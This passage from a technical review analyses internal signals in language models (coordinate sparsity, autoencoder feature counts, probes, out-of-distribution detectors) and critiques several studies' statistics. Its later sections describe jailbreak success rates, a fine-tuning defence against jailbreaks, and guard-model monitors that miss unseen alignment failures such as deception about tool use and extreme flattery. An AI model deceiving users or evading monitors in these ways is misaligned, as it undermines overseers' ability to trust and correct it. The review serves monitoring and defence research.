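The choice of axes matters when the model treats each coordinate separately, and researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. The clearest case is the neuron values inside an MLP, where a function such as ReLU acts on each value alone. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Rotating the axes therefore changes the result.

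No such function acts directly on the residual stream, but training can still make some of its axes special. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, scales each parameter's update using that parameter's recent gradients. It would therefore train a model and a rotated copy of it differently, even though both start out computing the same thing.

Outlier dimensions are evidence that this kind of asymmetry exists in trained models. In the context test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Top-5% Energy was between 0.57 and 0.76, whereas a random rotation would lower it to about 0.28, so that model's axes clearly differ from randomly chosen ones. The axes of the models that Jin and colleagues trained from scratch look nearly the same as random ones, with values between 0.26 and 0.31.

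However, a special axis need not stand for a concept. In several models, the outliers mostly push predictions towards common words. If almost every MLP neuron turned out to have one clear meaning, that would be a good reason to count active neurons, but not to treat residual-stream coordinates as if they were neurons. Each neuron writes to the residual stream along its own direction, which can involve thousands of coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, 14,336 neurons per layer write to the same 4,096 coordinates. One neuron can therefore make a dense contribution, and many neurons together can make one that is concentrated in a few coordinates.

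### Middle layers and the last layer

The two groups also looked at different depths. Jin and colleagues plotted concentration at every layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.2 1B for contexts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Concentration hardly differed between short and long contexts in the middle layers, but it differed sharply at the end of the network.

They also tested whether the difficulty of maths problems correlated with concentration. A positive correlation for Top-k Energy, or a negative one for effective rank, means that harder problems produced sparser states.

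| Model and layer | Top-5% Energy | Top-10% Energy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, last layer | 0.129 | 0.130 | −0.126 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, last layer | 0.271 | 0.271 | −0.135 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 8 | −0.072 | −0.089 | 0.052 |

At layer 8, all three measures show the opposite pattern, with slightly denser states for harder problems. But a correlation of −0.072 accounts for only about half a percent of the variation, so it is safer to conclude that the pattern is missing at this layer than that it is reversed. The last-layer correlations are modest too, with difficulty accounting for about 7 percent of the variation in Top-5% Energy in the 1.5B model and less than 2 percent in the 3B model.

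The feature results come mainly from the middle and later layers: layer 6 of 8 in the small GPT-2, layer 19 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, and layer 9 of 12 in Pythia-160m, where shuffling words had its largest effect. The correlation was measured at layer 8 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is proportionally earlier than any of these, so it does not show how concentration changes where the feature counts rise most. The layer-by-layer plots are more useful, and they suggest that concentration changes little there.

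Less is known about features at the last layer. In Pythia-160m, shuffling words changed the last-layer count by only a few features. Suresh and colleagues report that their energy score separates clean from misspelled text about equally well whichever layer of GPT-2 small they use. The feature signal may therefore reach that model's last layer, although the energy score does not count features.

Both papers include results for Llama 3.1 8B. Harder maths problems made its last hidden state more concentrated, while typos activated more features at layer 19. The choice of model therefore can't fully explain the different results. The inputs, the layer and the token could each contribute.

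### What the final normalisation could do

The sharp change at the end of the network might partly come from where researchers read the last hidden state. After the last layer, Llama and Qwen models normalise the vector $x$ before they score tokens:

$$y_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}.$$

Dividing by the root mean square scales every coordinate by the same factor, so Top-k Energy stays the same. Multiplying by the learned gains $g_i$ changes Top-k Energy, because each coordinate has its own gain.

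Suppose an easy input produces the state (1, 3, 3, 3) and a hard input produces (3, 3, 3, 1). The largest coordinate holds 32 percent of the squared size in both. With gains of 3, 1, 1 and 1, and leaving out the division, the easy state becomes (3, 3, 3, 3) and the hard one becomes (9, 3, 3, 1). The largest coordinate then holds 25 percent in the easy state and 81 percent in the hard one. The gains add no information about the input, but they turn a difference in direction into a 56-point difference in concentration.

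Researchers can easily include this step without noticing. Hugging Face's Transformers library returns a list of hidden states, which for the 12-layer GPT-2 has 13 entries: one for the input vectors and one for each layer. A user on the company's forum asked, in the thread *Last layer hidden state*, whether the last entry comes before or after the final normalisation. In the library's code for GPT-2, Llama and Qwen2.5 models, it comes after, while all the earlier entries are unnormalised. The last point in a layer-by-layer plot made from this list therefore measures something different from the other points.

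The numbers for the models trained from scratch suggest that Jin and colleagues did read the normalised state. An earlier version of their paper gives the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, which we can divide by the number of coordinates (64 per attention head).

| Parameters | Coordinates | Sum of absolute values, easy set | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 billion | 512 | 413.5 | 0.81 |
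| 0.17 billion (2,000 steps) | 1,024 | 817.6 | 0.80 |
| 1.34 billion (1,500 steps) | 2,048 | 1,608.1 | 0.79 |

Values drawn from a bell curve with a root mean square of 1 have a mean absolute value of about 0.80. Three models of different widths and depths all come within 0.02 of this. Such close agreement is expected if the states were measured after a final normalisation whose gains have stayed near 1, their usual starting value. It would be a strange coincidence for unnormalised states, which can have any length.

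Gains so close to 1 can't have created the difference between easy and hard inputs in these models, but that difference was only about half a percentage point. Pretrained models train for far longer, and their gains can become much more uneven. It is unknown whether uneven gains explain any of the larger differences in those models. This is easy to check by computing Top-k Energy from the same state just before and just after the final normalisation. If the gap between easy and hard inputs already exists before normalisation, the gains did not create it, though they could still have made it larger or smaller.

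The choice also affects comparisons with feature counts. Suresh and colleagues took the residual stream directly after each block, which at the last layer means before the final normalisation. An autoencoder trained on those vectors would not suit the normalised ones.

### One token or a whole prompt

Jin and colleagues measured one vector per prompt, at the last input token. Suresh and colleagues counted the distinct features that became active in the small GPT-2 at any point in a story. That count can rise even if no single hidden state has more active features.

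If a story contains the word "dog" four times and the same two features activate each time, the word contributes two distinct features. Now suppose the word is misspelled four different ways, and each typo keeps the first feature active but replaces the second with a different new one. The word then contributes five distinct features, although each occurrence still activates only two. Part of the 30 percent rise in the small GPT-2 could come from this loss of repetition.

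It is unlikely to explain all of the feature finding, because the average counts per token also rose for shuffled text and random tokens.

For random tokens, the two counts moved in opposite directions in both models that Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal studied. In GPT-2 Small, the average number of active features per token rose, while the number of distinct features used over the whole dataset fell from 24,390 to 22,901. This can happen if each random token activates more features but the tokens mostly share the same ones. For example, if three ordinary tokens activate features A and B, C and D, and E and F, there are two features per token and six in all. If two random tokens each activate A, B and C and a third activates A, B and D, there are three per token but only four in all.

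Interpreting the real numbers requires some caution, because limiting each token to 64 features affects only the dataset-wide counts. English text also used 99 percent of GPT-2 Small's dictionary, so the dataset-wide count could barely increase.

One result does concern the last input token. Suresh and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B nearly 10,000 jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse. At layer 19, successful jailbreaks activated more features at the last token than unsuccessful ones. Higher feature counts can therefore occur at the position where Jin and colleagues found sparser states, though in an earlier layer.

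This result is weak evidence about unfamiliarity, because both groups of prompts were adversarial. It also has the same weakness as the work on last hidden states. At the last token, the model is about to start either a refusal or an answer, and the feature count may reflect which one comes next.

The inputs also differ, since typos mainly make a question less familiar and extra answer options mainly make it harder. A difficult maths problem in correct English might concentrate the last hidden state without activating any unusual features. If so, one finding would be about difficulty and the other about distribution shift, and the two would not conflict.

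The two studies come closest to overlapping in their tests of random input, but those tests differ. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal counted features throughout sequences of random tokens. Jin and colleagues put a single random word before an ordinary question and measured the state at the end of that question.

### A change in the model or a gap in the dictionary

An autoencoder's weights are fixed once it is trained, so a different feature count always means that the hidden state has changed. The count can rise even when the model is not representing more things, because the autoencoder may lack a direction for the new state and have to approximate it with several existing ones.

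In the example of the two-feature dictionary, suppose the model uses the direction (1, 0) as a single signal for "this word is misspelled". Training on correctly spelled text would not teach an autoencoder that direction, so it would represent the signal with both of its features. The number of active features would rise from one to two, although the model used only one concept.

This example can't describe the small GPT-2 exactly, because that model's training data contained no typos and so would not have taught it such a signal. But its hidden states for misspelled text can still lie in directions that are rare for clean text. The autoencoder was trained only on clean stories, so it would fit those states badly too. Autoencoders with other random starting points gave nearly identical energy scores, so the result is not an accident of one dictionary. But all the dictionaries could share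 a gap because they were trained on the same clean text.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the autoencoder's training data differ more clearly from the model's. Goodfire trained the autoencoder on hidden states from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, whereas Llama was trained on a much wider range of text. An input could therefore resemble Llama's training data but not the autoencoder's.

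Suresh and colleagues use the autoencoder as a stand-in for the model, which they state assumes that it explains most of the variation in ordinary hidden states. They found that reconstruction error also rose on unfamiliar text. If the model had only combined more of the concepts already in the autoencoder's dictionary, the autoencoder should still have reconstructed the states fairly well. The larger error therefore suggests that at least part of the change lies outside the dictionary.

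A common way to check an autoencoder is to put its reconstruction back into the model and measure how much worse the predictions get. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found a case where this check is misleading. In Gemma-2B, the reconstruction changed the model's loss by an average of 0.50 bits on English but by only 0.14 bits on random tokens. As the researchers point out, the predictions on random tokens were close to random guessing with or without the autoencoder, so they could not get much worse. The smaller change therefore does not mean that the autoencoder worked better on random tokens.

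Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a second autoencoder on the same model, using both clean and misspelled text. If misspelled text still activated more features, a gap in the first dictionary would not be the main cause. If the difference disappeared, the original count would mostly have measured how rare a hidden state was in the first autoencoder's training data. That count could still help detect unfamiliar inputs, but it would not show that extra concepts had distracted the model.

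### Measures that avoid both problems

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a set of points varies locally. It does not depend on the coordinate axes or on a dictionary. Points along a curved wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1 even if the wire winds through a space with 4,096 coordinates.

One common estimate uses the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points are locally spread evenly in $D$ dimensions, then

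$$D \approx \frac{1}{\text{average of } \ln(r_2/r_1)}.$$

An average of 0.5 gives a dimension of 2, and an average of 0.1 gives 10. In a space with many dimensions, the second neighbour is usually only slightly further away than the first, because so much of the room is at larger distances.

Shuffled text would be a good test, since it keeps the same words but removes their structure. The intrinsic dimension should rise if each shuffled passage activated a different mixture of features, and fall if all the passages produced similar states. Researchers would have to say which points they compared, because the last tokens of many prompts and all the tokens of one prompt could give different results.

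Two results from earlier sections suggest that a model's hidden states become more alike for text it predicts poorly. Li and colleagues found that hidden vectors point in more similar directions where a model predicts text less well. In the work on time series, the covariance rank of a model's states for text fell sharply as the model became worse at predicting text. Rotation affects neither measure.

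That is compatible with more features per token, as long as the same features keep recurring, as in the example with three random tokens. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's per-token and dataset-wide counts fit this explanation. The typo experiment fits it less well, because the number of distinct features in a story rose. So the explanation may hold for only some kinds of unfamiliar input.

The number of MLP neurons that fire would be another useful measure, since it needs no autoencoder and the architecture determines which units are counted. A rise on misspelled text would support the idea that the model itself is doing something broader, and a fall would support the idea that it uses less of its network. But neurons differ in how strongly they write to the residual stream, so researchers would also need to weight them by the size of their contribution.

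### Both measures on the same vectors

Researchers could settle whether the two findings conflict by computing coordinate concentration and the feature count from the same hidden states, while varying unfamiliarity and difficulty separately. They could take easy and hard questions, make a clean and a misspelled copy of each, and record the hidden state of the last input token at every layer. The last few words should be free of typos in both copies so that the last token is the same.

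The small GPT-2 is the obvious place to start, because Suresh and colleagues have already trained an autoencoder for each of its eight layers. Top-k Energy could be added to their typo test without any new training. But finding no change in concentration there would not be decisive, because the smallest model that Jin and colleagues trained from scratch doesn't show the full order from easy to hard. That model has the same depth and width as the small GPT-2 and also reads single characters.

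Testing Llama 3.1 8B would be more informative, because each group has already found its effect in that model. An autoencoder exists for layer 19, but the last layer would need a new one, trained on both misspelled and clean text. Researchers should also compute Top-k Energy before and after the final normalisation, and after a random rotation. The rotation would show how much of the effect depends on the original axes.

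| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Concentration and feature count rise in the same states | Both findings hold, and sparser coordinates do not mean fewer features |
| Typos raise only the feature count, and hard questions raise only concentration | One finding is about distribution shift and the other about difficulty |
| The feature count rises in the middle layers, and concentration rises only at the end | The findings describe different stages of the computation |
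| Concentration rises while the feature count falls in the same states | The model does use fewer features on those inputs, as Jin and colleagues propose |

The two findings would conflict only if the last result appeared on misspelled text, where Suresh and colleagues expect the feature count to rise. If it appeared on hard but correctly spelled questions, each group could be right about its own inputs.

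## Using internal signals to detect shift and prevent errors

Jin and colleagues use sparsity to choose worked examples for a prompt. Suresh and colleagues use autoencoder features to try to detect unfamiliar text, choose training data and make a model harder to attack. For these purposes, the signal must be informative about a single input, not just differ on average between groups of inputs. It must also be more informative than signals that are easier to compute, such as the length of the question.

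### Choosing worked examples by sparsity

Language models often solve a problem better when the prompt first shows a few solved ones. Jin and colleagues compute the Top-k Energy of the last hidden state for each example in a candidate pool, then sort the pool into difficulty levels with cut-offs at fixed percentiles. For a new problem, they use Sentence-BERT, a small model that turns text into a vector, to retrieve the candidates closest in meaning. They then compute the new problem's Top-k Energy and keep the retrieved candidates from the same difficulty level.

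With these examples, Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.6 percent of MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. It solved 75.2 percent with Auto-CoT, an existing method that chooses examples by clustering. The difference is seven problems (383 against 376). If the two methods were equally good and exactly one of them was right on 50 of the problems, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about $\sqrt{50} \approx 7$. A lead of seven would be convincing only if there were fewer than about ten such problems.

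Even a real gain might come from the similarity filter rather than from sparsity. A fair test would keep the filter but pick the difficulty level at random, or match on human difficulty labels instead of sparsity.

Sparsity also may not reliably indicate how difficult a single problem is. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the changes "may not be obvious for individual samples", and the correlations between difficulty and Top-5% Energy were only 0.27 and 0.13 in two smaller Qwen2.5 models. If the two quantities follow a joint normal distribution, the harder of two random problems has the sparser state 59 percent of the time at the higher correlation and 54 percent at the lower one, compared with 50 percent by chance.

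### Probes that predict failure

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights using labelled examples, such as questions the model answered correctly or incorrectly. Unlike Top-k Energy, a probe needs labels, but training on them can identify which coordinates help predict the label.

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used probes to read the hidden state before the model wrote anything. On competition problems whose difficulty is known from students' results, the probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty. This is much higher than the 0.27 from Jin and colleagues, though the models and problems differ. The probes predicted the model's own success rate less well, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.64. A classifier given only weighted word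 counts reached 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty and 0.25 to 0.47 for the success rate. Much of the information is therefore already in the wording.

The table shows how well the probes predicted success on maths problems. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model | Success rate | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, word counts | AUROC, question length |
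|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 72% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 81% | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 87% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 91% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 92% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The Qwen rows use one answer per problem, and the GPT-OSS rows use a majority vote over five answers. The probe usually performs best, but question length was a better predictor for Qwen2.5-1.5B. In GPT-OSS-20B, more reasoning raised accuracy but made failures harder to predict. A small nonlinear network recovered most of the lost predictive performance at the high reasoning setting, reaching 0.76.

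Lugoloobi and colleagues then used the probes to choose a model from a pool for each question. This matched the best single model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark at up to 70 percent lower cost.

Probes can also work on question sets they weren't trained on. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia, and these predicted success on other knowledge tests better than the models' stated confidence did. The method was much weaker on school maths, where Lugoloobi and colleagues put its AUROC at about 0.6 to 0.7.

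### Difficulty of the problem or quality of the attempt

A probe can score well just by recognising hard problems. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) controls for one simple sign of difficulty, prompt length. Length alone predicted better than chance whether a model's code would pass its tests, so the analysis also removed the part of each hidden-state coordinate that length could predict linearly.

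*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) tests how well problem difficulty alone predicts whether a model's answer is correct. On 192,000 answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, a measure of difficulty that ignored the written reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.873. Bulut also rebuilt a published type of probe that reads hidden states early in an answer. After four tokens, the probe scored 0.849 across all problems, but only 0.496, about chance, when it compared attempts at the same problem.

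Both results are possible because the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of success–failure pairs that come from the same problem. Many studies collect one attempt per problem, so $\lambda$ is zero. A high score then shows that the probe can rank problems, but not that it can distinguish a successful attempt from a failed one on the same problem.

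*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result. A probe that read the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before any answer appeared, scored 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a word-count classifier on the same text. Some signal remained in comparisons between two answers to the same question. Across questions, however, methods using the hidden states did not outperform every method that read only the visible text.

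How much this matters depends on the use. A system that sends hard questions to a stronger model only needs to estimate how difficult a problem is, but one that stops an attempt that is going wrong needs information about the attempt itself. There is much less evidence that internal signals provide that information.

### The energy score against simpler detectors

For detecting unfamiliar text, Suresh and colleagues compared their energy score, which combines reconstruction error with a weighted sum of feature strengths, with two standard measures. One was entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. The other was Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a hidden state $x$ lies from the average familiar state $\mu$:

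$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much familiar states vary in each direction. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and the two vary independently. A state 5 units from the average along the first direction has a distance of 0.5, which is ordinary, while a state 5 units away along the second has a distance of 5, which is extreme.

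The table shows how well each measure separated clean from misspelled stories in the small GPT-2.

| Measure | AUROC, typos in 20% of words | AUROC, typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The energy score did best, but Mahalanobis distance came close and doesn't need an autoencoder. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) had already found in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that cosine distance, another simple measure, beat the other detectors they tried on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters.

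At 20 percent typos, entropy, which measures uncertainty about the next character, hardly distinguished the two kinds of text. Such uncertainty therefore cannot explain most of what the energy score detected, which bears on the dispute over what internal signals reflect. The comparison did not include Top-k Energy, which would be easy to add.

When 20 percent of words had typos, the energy score had a correlation of 0.09 with entropy and −0.07 with Mahalanobis distance. Suresh and colleagues conclude that their score captures something distinct. The low correlations show that it ranks lightly misspelled texts differently, but not that the difference is useful, since a random number would also have a correlation near zero. When 80 percent of words had typos, the correlations rose to 0.43 and 0.66. A better test would be whether the energy score and Mahalanobis distance together detect more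 than either does alone.

### Choosing training data with the energy score

Suresh and colleagues also asked which misspelled texts best teach a model to read typos. They sorted the texts by energy score into ten equal-sized groups and fine-tuned a separate copy of the small GPT-2 on each. They excluded the typos from the loss so that the model would learn to read them without producing them. They then evaluated every copy on the same kind of validation text, which covered the full range of energy scores.

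When texts were ranked by their scores at layer 6, copies trained on texts above the 70th percentile ended with a loss more than 3 percent lower than the copy trained on the lowest tenth. With typos in 80 percent of words, the copy trained on the highest tenth also needed only two-thirds as many training steps to match the loss of the copy trained on the lowest tenth. At some other layers, texts with mid-range scores helped the most.

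A random sample of the same size is a more useful baseline than the lowest tenth, since nobody would deliberately choose the least informative texts. If we set the loss for the lowest group to 100, the ten groups average 97.8 and the best one reaches 96.8. A random sample that did as well as the average group would therefore have a loss only about 1 percent higher than the best group's.

The comparison with other selection methods has a similar problem, because each figure is relative to the lowest group under the same method. The best groups chosen by Mahalanobis distance and entropy reached 98.1 and 99.7, so the energy score separates useful from less useful texts more sharply, but these figures alone don't show which method gives the lowest loss. Suresh and colleagues describe the gains in Llama 3.1 8B, which had probably seen many typos already, as "fairly minimal".

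### Which features are active

Two newer detectors use which features are active rather than how many. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) describes a detector for requests outside a service's intended subject. At each layer of a Gemma 2 model, the detector averages each feature's strength over all tokens, discards features that are common in all text, and keeps the ten strongest. It estimates from in-domain text how often each feature at one layer occurs with each feature at the next. An input gets a high score if its feature pairs are rare in that text.

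They compare this with a likelihood ratio, which requires a second copy of the model fine-tuned on in-domain text. An input is probably in-domain if the fine-tuned copy gives it a much higher probability than the original does. The table shows results for the 2-billion-parameter model. False alarms are the share of in-domain texts that the detector flags when it is set to catch 95 percent of out-of-domain texts.

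| In-domain text | Other text | AUROC, feature pairs | AUROC, likelihood ratio | False alarms, feature pairs | False alarms, likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Short film reviews (SST-2) | 0.978 | 0.999 | 11% | 0.3% |
| Newsgroup posts | Long film reviews (IMDB) | 0.917 | 0.998 | 62% | 0.7% |
| One news topic | Three other topics (AGNews) | 0.92 | 0.77 | 36% | 73% |
| Five kinds of assistant request | Two other kinds (SNIPS) | 0.970 | 0.975 | 15% | 15% |
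| 150 kinds of request | Other requests (CLINC150) | 0.739 | 0.866 | 83% | 56% |

The AGNews row averages four tests, one for each topic. The texts in these tests are all news and differ only in subject, and the feature method clearly won. The simpler method won by a wide margin when the texts came from different sources. The feature method failed on CLINC150, and Shaheen and Mendelson suggest that the autoencoder's features are too coarse to distinguish 150 narrow purposes.

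Replacing the features with the 32 largest coordinates of the raw hidden state, while keeping the same scoring method, lowered average AUROC on the news topics from 0.91 to 0.75. The largest coordinates therefore carry some information about a text's subject, but much less than the active features do.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to image classifiers. It encodes a picture with autoencoders at several layers and compares the result with the average code for the classifier's predicted class. With a vision transformer, the method reached an average AUROC of 0.924 on pictures with unfamiliar content, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. With an older type of network, the lead was smaller, at 0.896 to 0.893. Even the vision transformer version accepted 26 percent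 of the unfamiliar pictures when set to accept 95 percent of the familiar ones.

Both methods fix the number of active features in advance, so they can't use the increase in that number that Suresh and colleagues found. The methods' results suggest that counting active features leaves out much of the information those features contain about an input.

### Monitors for failures nobody foresaw

Detecting unfamiliar text is most valuable when that text leads to harm. Developers often run a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations as safe or unsafe, alongside the main model. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested guards on kinds of harm they had not seen in training. They trained their own guards on restricted data and held back seven kinds of failure, including deception about the use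 of software tools, extreme flattery and insecure code.

When each monitor was set to flag 1 percent of safe, familiar conversations, a guard built on Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8 percent of unsafe conversations of familiar kinds, but on average only 38.8 percent of unsafe conversations of new kinds.

Feng and colleagues then added two signals of unfamiliarity, the Mahalanobis distance of the guard's final hidden layer and perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives every token a probability of one in eight, the perplexity is 8. With both signals, the monitor caught 45.7 percent. On the two kinds of tool deception and on insecure code, every method caught less than 20 percent. In tool deception only a few words are unusual, so averaging over the whole conversation dilutes the perplexity signal.

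The gain also brought more false alarms. When the researchers translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the guard alone flagged none of them, while the guard with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4 percent. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's reference data reduced this to 7.6 percent and left the detection of unsafe conversations unchanged. Developers can therefore fix a known source of false alarms with a few examples, but a false alarm rate measured on familiar text does not predict the rate when a new group of users arrives.

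### How few false alarms a detector needs

Detectors of rare events face a further difficulty. Let $p$ be the share of inputs that a detector should catch, $r$ the share of those that it does catch, and $f$ the share of all other inputs that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}.$$

Suppose 100 out of 100,000 inputs are of the kind we want to catch. The table applies published error rates to this case. For the energy score, the threshold is measured in standard deviations above the mean for clean text, and the unfamiliar texts have typos in 80 percent of words.

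| Detector | Caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 99,900 | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, 2 standard deviations | 100 | 2,298 | 4% |
| Energy score, 3 standard deviations | 89 | 200 | 31% |
| Guard with perplexity and Mahalanobis distance | 46 | 999 | 4% |

Suresh and colleagues report 98.8 percent overall accuracy at a threshold of two standard deviations, but their test had as many misspelled texts as clean ones. When unfamiliar texts are rare, 24 of every 25 alarms are false. The task is also easy, since a spellchecker would flag text with typos in most of its words. When only 20 percent of words have typos, the AUROC is 0.815. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, a detector with that AUROC and a 1 percent false alarm rate would catch only about 15 percent of the misspelled texts.

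A detector that catches 90 percent of the targets must flag fewer than about 1 in 1,100 ordinary inputs for half of its alarms to be real, and fewer than about 1 in 10,000 for nine in ten to be real. None of the language-model detectors above has been shown to achieve such a low rate on varied, real traffic. Whether that matters depends on what an alarm triggers. A second automatic check can be worthwhile even if only 4 percent of alarms are real, but at that rate refusals would annoy 24 users for each real case.

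Ordinary mistakes are more common than rare shifts, so they are easier to act on. At low reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B failed on 134 of every 1,000 maths problems. With the linear probe's AUROC of 0.78 and the same assumption about the scores, flagging half of the failures would also flag about 119 successes, so 36 percent of the flags would be right. At high reasoning, with 80 failures and an AUROC of 0.64, only about 12 percent of the flags would be right. Failures become rarer as models improve, and in this model they also became harder to predict.

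### Pulling features towards a reference

Suresh and colleagues also try to correct the hidden states, mainly on the jailbreaks for which they had already compared feature counts. A detector based only on the number of extra features distinguished successful from unsuccessful jailbreaks with 67.8 percent accuracy. Always guessing "unsuccessful" would have been right 54 percent of the time, so the count is too weak a signal for blocking individual prompts.

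They therefore fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B so that successful jailbreaks would produce layer-19 features closer in strength to those of unsuccessful ones. The target for each feature was its average strength at the last token of unsuccessful jailbreaks. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and applied it only to the attention blocks before layer 19.

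On 1,988 held-out prompts, the share of successful jailbreaks fell from 46 to 7 percent, while accuracy on MMLU fell by only 0.09 points. The model's refusal rate on harmless requests that look harmful also fell, from 3.5 to 3.0 percent, so it was not simply refusing more often.

The effect is large and has few visible side effects, but it is poor evidence that unfamiliarity was the problem. The reference inputs were also attacks, but ones the model refused. Their average features, like the feature counts at the last token, probably reflect the coming refusal. Training the model to produce the same features on other prompts would then teach it to refuse those prompts, whether or not they were unfamiliar.

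Suresh and colleagues compare the result with Llama Prompt Guard 2, a separate classifier from Meta that flagged only 48.3 percent of the same prompts. Their method had an advantage because it was trained on about 8,000 prompts from the same collection. A comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model is trained to refuse those 8,000 prompts, would better show whether the autoencoder adds anything to the defence.

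The second case is closer to ordinary distribution shift. Spoken-SQuAD contains reading passages transcribed by speech-recognition software, with some words misheard or wrongly split. Each passage has a clean original. Suresh and colleagues trained the model on 5,000 pairs to make the transcripts' features resemble the average features of the clean passages. They then measured how often its answers to questions about other passages exactly matched the correct answers.

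| Model | Transcripts | Clean text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 49.45% | 59.97% | 10.52 points |
| After retraining | 58.33% | 67.88% | 9.55 points |

Suresh and colleagues' claim that the retrained model nearly closes the gap to clean text holds only if we compare its accuracy on transcripts with the original model's accuracy on clean text. When the same model reads both, retraining shrinks the gap from 10.5 to 9.6 points. If all four accuracies come from the 5,351 validation questions, each has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so this narrowing could be due to chance.

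The retraining raised scores by 8.9 points on the transcripts and by 7.9 points on clean text, which has no transcription errors. If it had worked by removing the spurious features that those errors cause, clean text should have gained little. Nearly 90 percent of the improvement therefore has nothing to do with the shift. The model may have become better at the task in general, or it may only have learned to give shorter answers, which would raise its score because an exact-match test counts a correct answer with extra words as wrong. Scoring the answers by meaning would distinguish these possibilities. Retraining the model towards the average features of the transcripts would test the spurious-feature explanation, because a similar gain would show that the clean reference was not what helped.

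## Whether interpretability tools still work on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers fit probes and autoencoders to hidden states from a chosen set of texts, which makes these tools accurate on similar states but does little to control how they behave on others. Models fail more often on unfamiliar inputs, so the tools may be least reliable on the inputs where people most need them.

Suppose we train a probe to detect false statements, using training data in which every false statement is badly written and every true one is well written. One coordinate of the hidden state is +1 for false statements and −1 for true ones, and another is +1 for bad writing and −1 for good. A probe that adds half of each coordinate gives +1 for every false training statement and −1 for every true one. But a well-written false statement has the state (1, −1) and scores 0. More examples of the same kind would not reveal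 the problem, because falsehood and bad writing always occur together in them.

A probe's confidence doesn't show whether an input is unfamiliar. A logistic regression probe converts its score $s$ into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$, so a score of 2 gives 88 percent and a score of 4 gives 98 percent. The probe can therefore give a more confident answer for a state far from all its training examples than for a typical state. Changes at right angles to the probe's weights, however large, don't affect the score.

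### Simplified models that match only on familiar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested how well a simplified version of a model predicts what the original will do. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open. It does this in the second layer's attention block, which compares a "query" vector from the current token with a "key" vector from each earlier token.

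The researchers collected these vectors from 1,000 training strings and kept only the directions in which they varied most. A simplified model with only four directions made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings with familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original still closed almost every bracket correctly, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Anyone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handled unfamiliar patterns.

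Another simplification had the opposite problem. The researchers made the second layer attend only to the highest-scoring token instead of spreading its attention over several. This version matched the original except on strings nested more deeply than those in training, where the original was right about 75 percent of the time and the simplified version did slightly better. The change did not depend on any data, so a simplification can still differ from the model on unfamiliar inputs even if it wasn't fitted to familiar ones.

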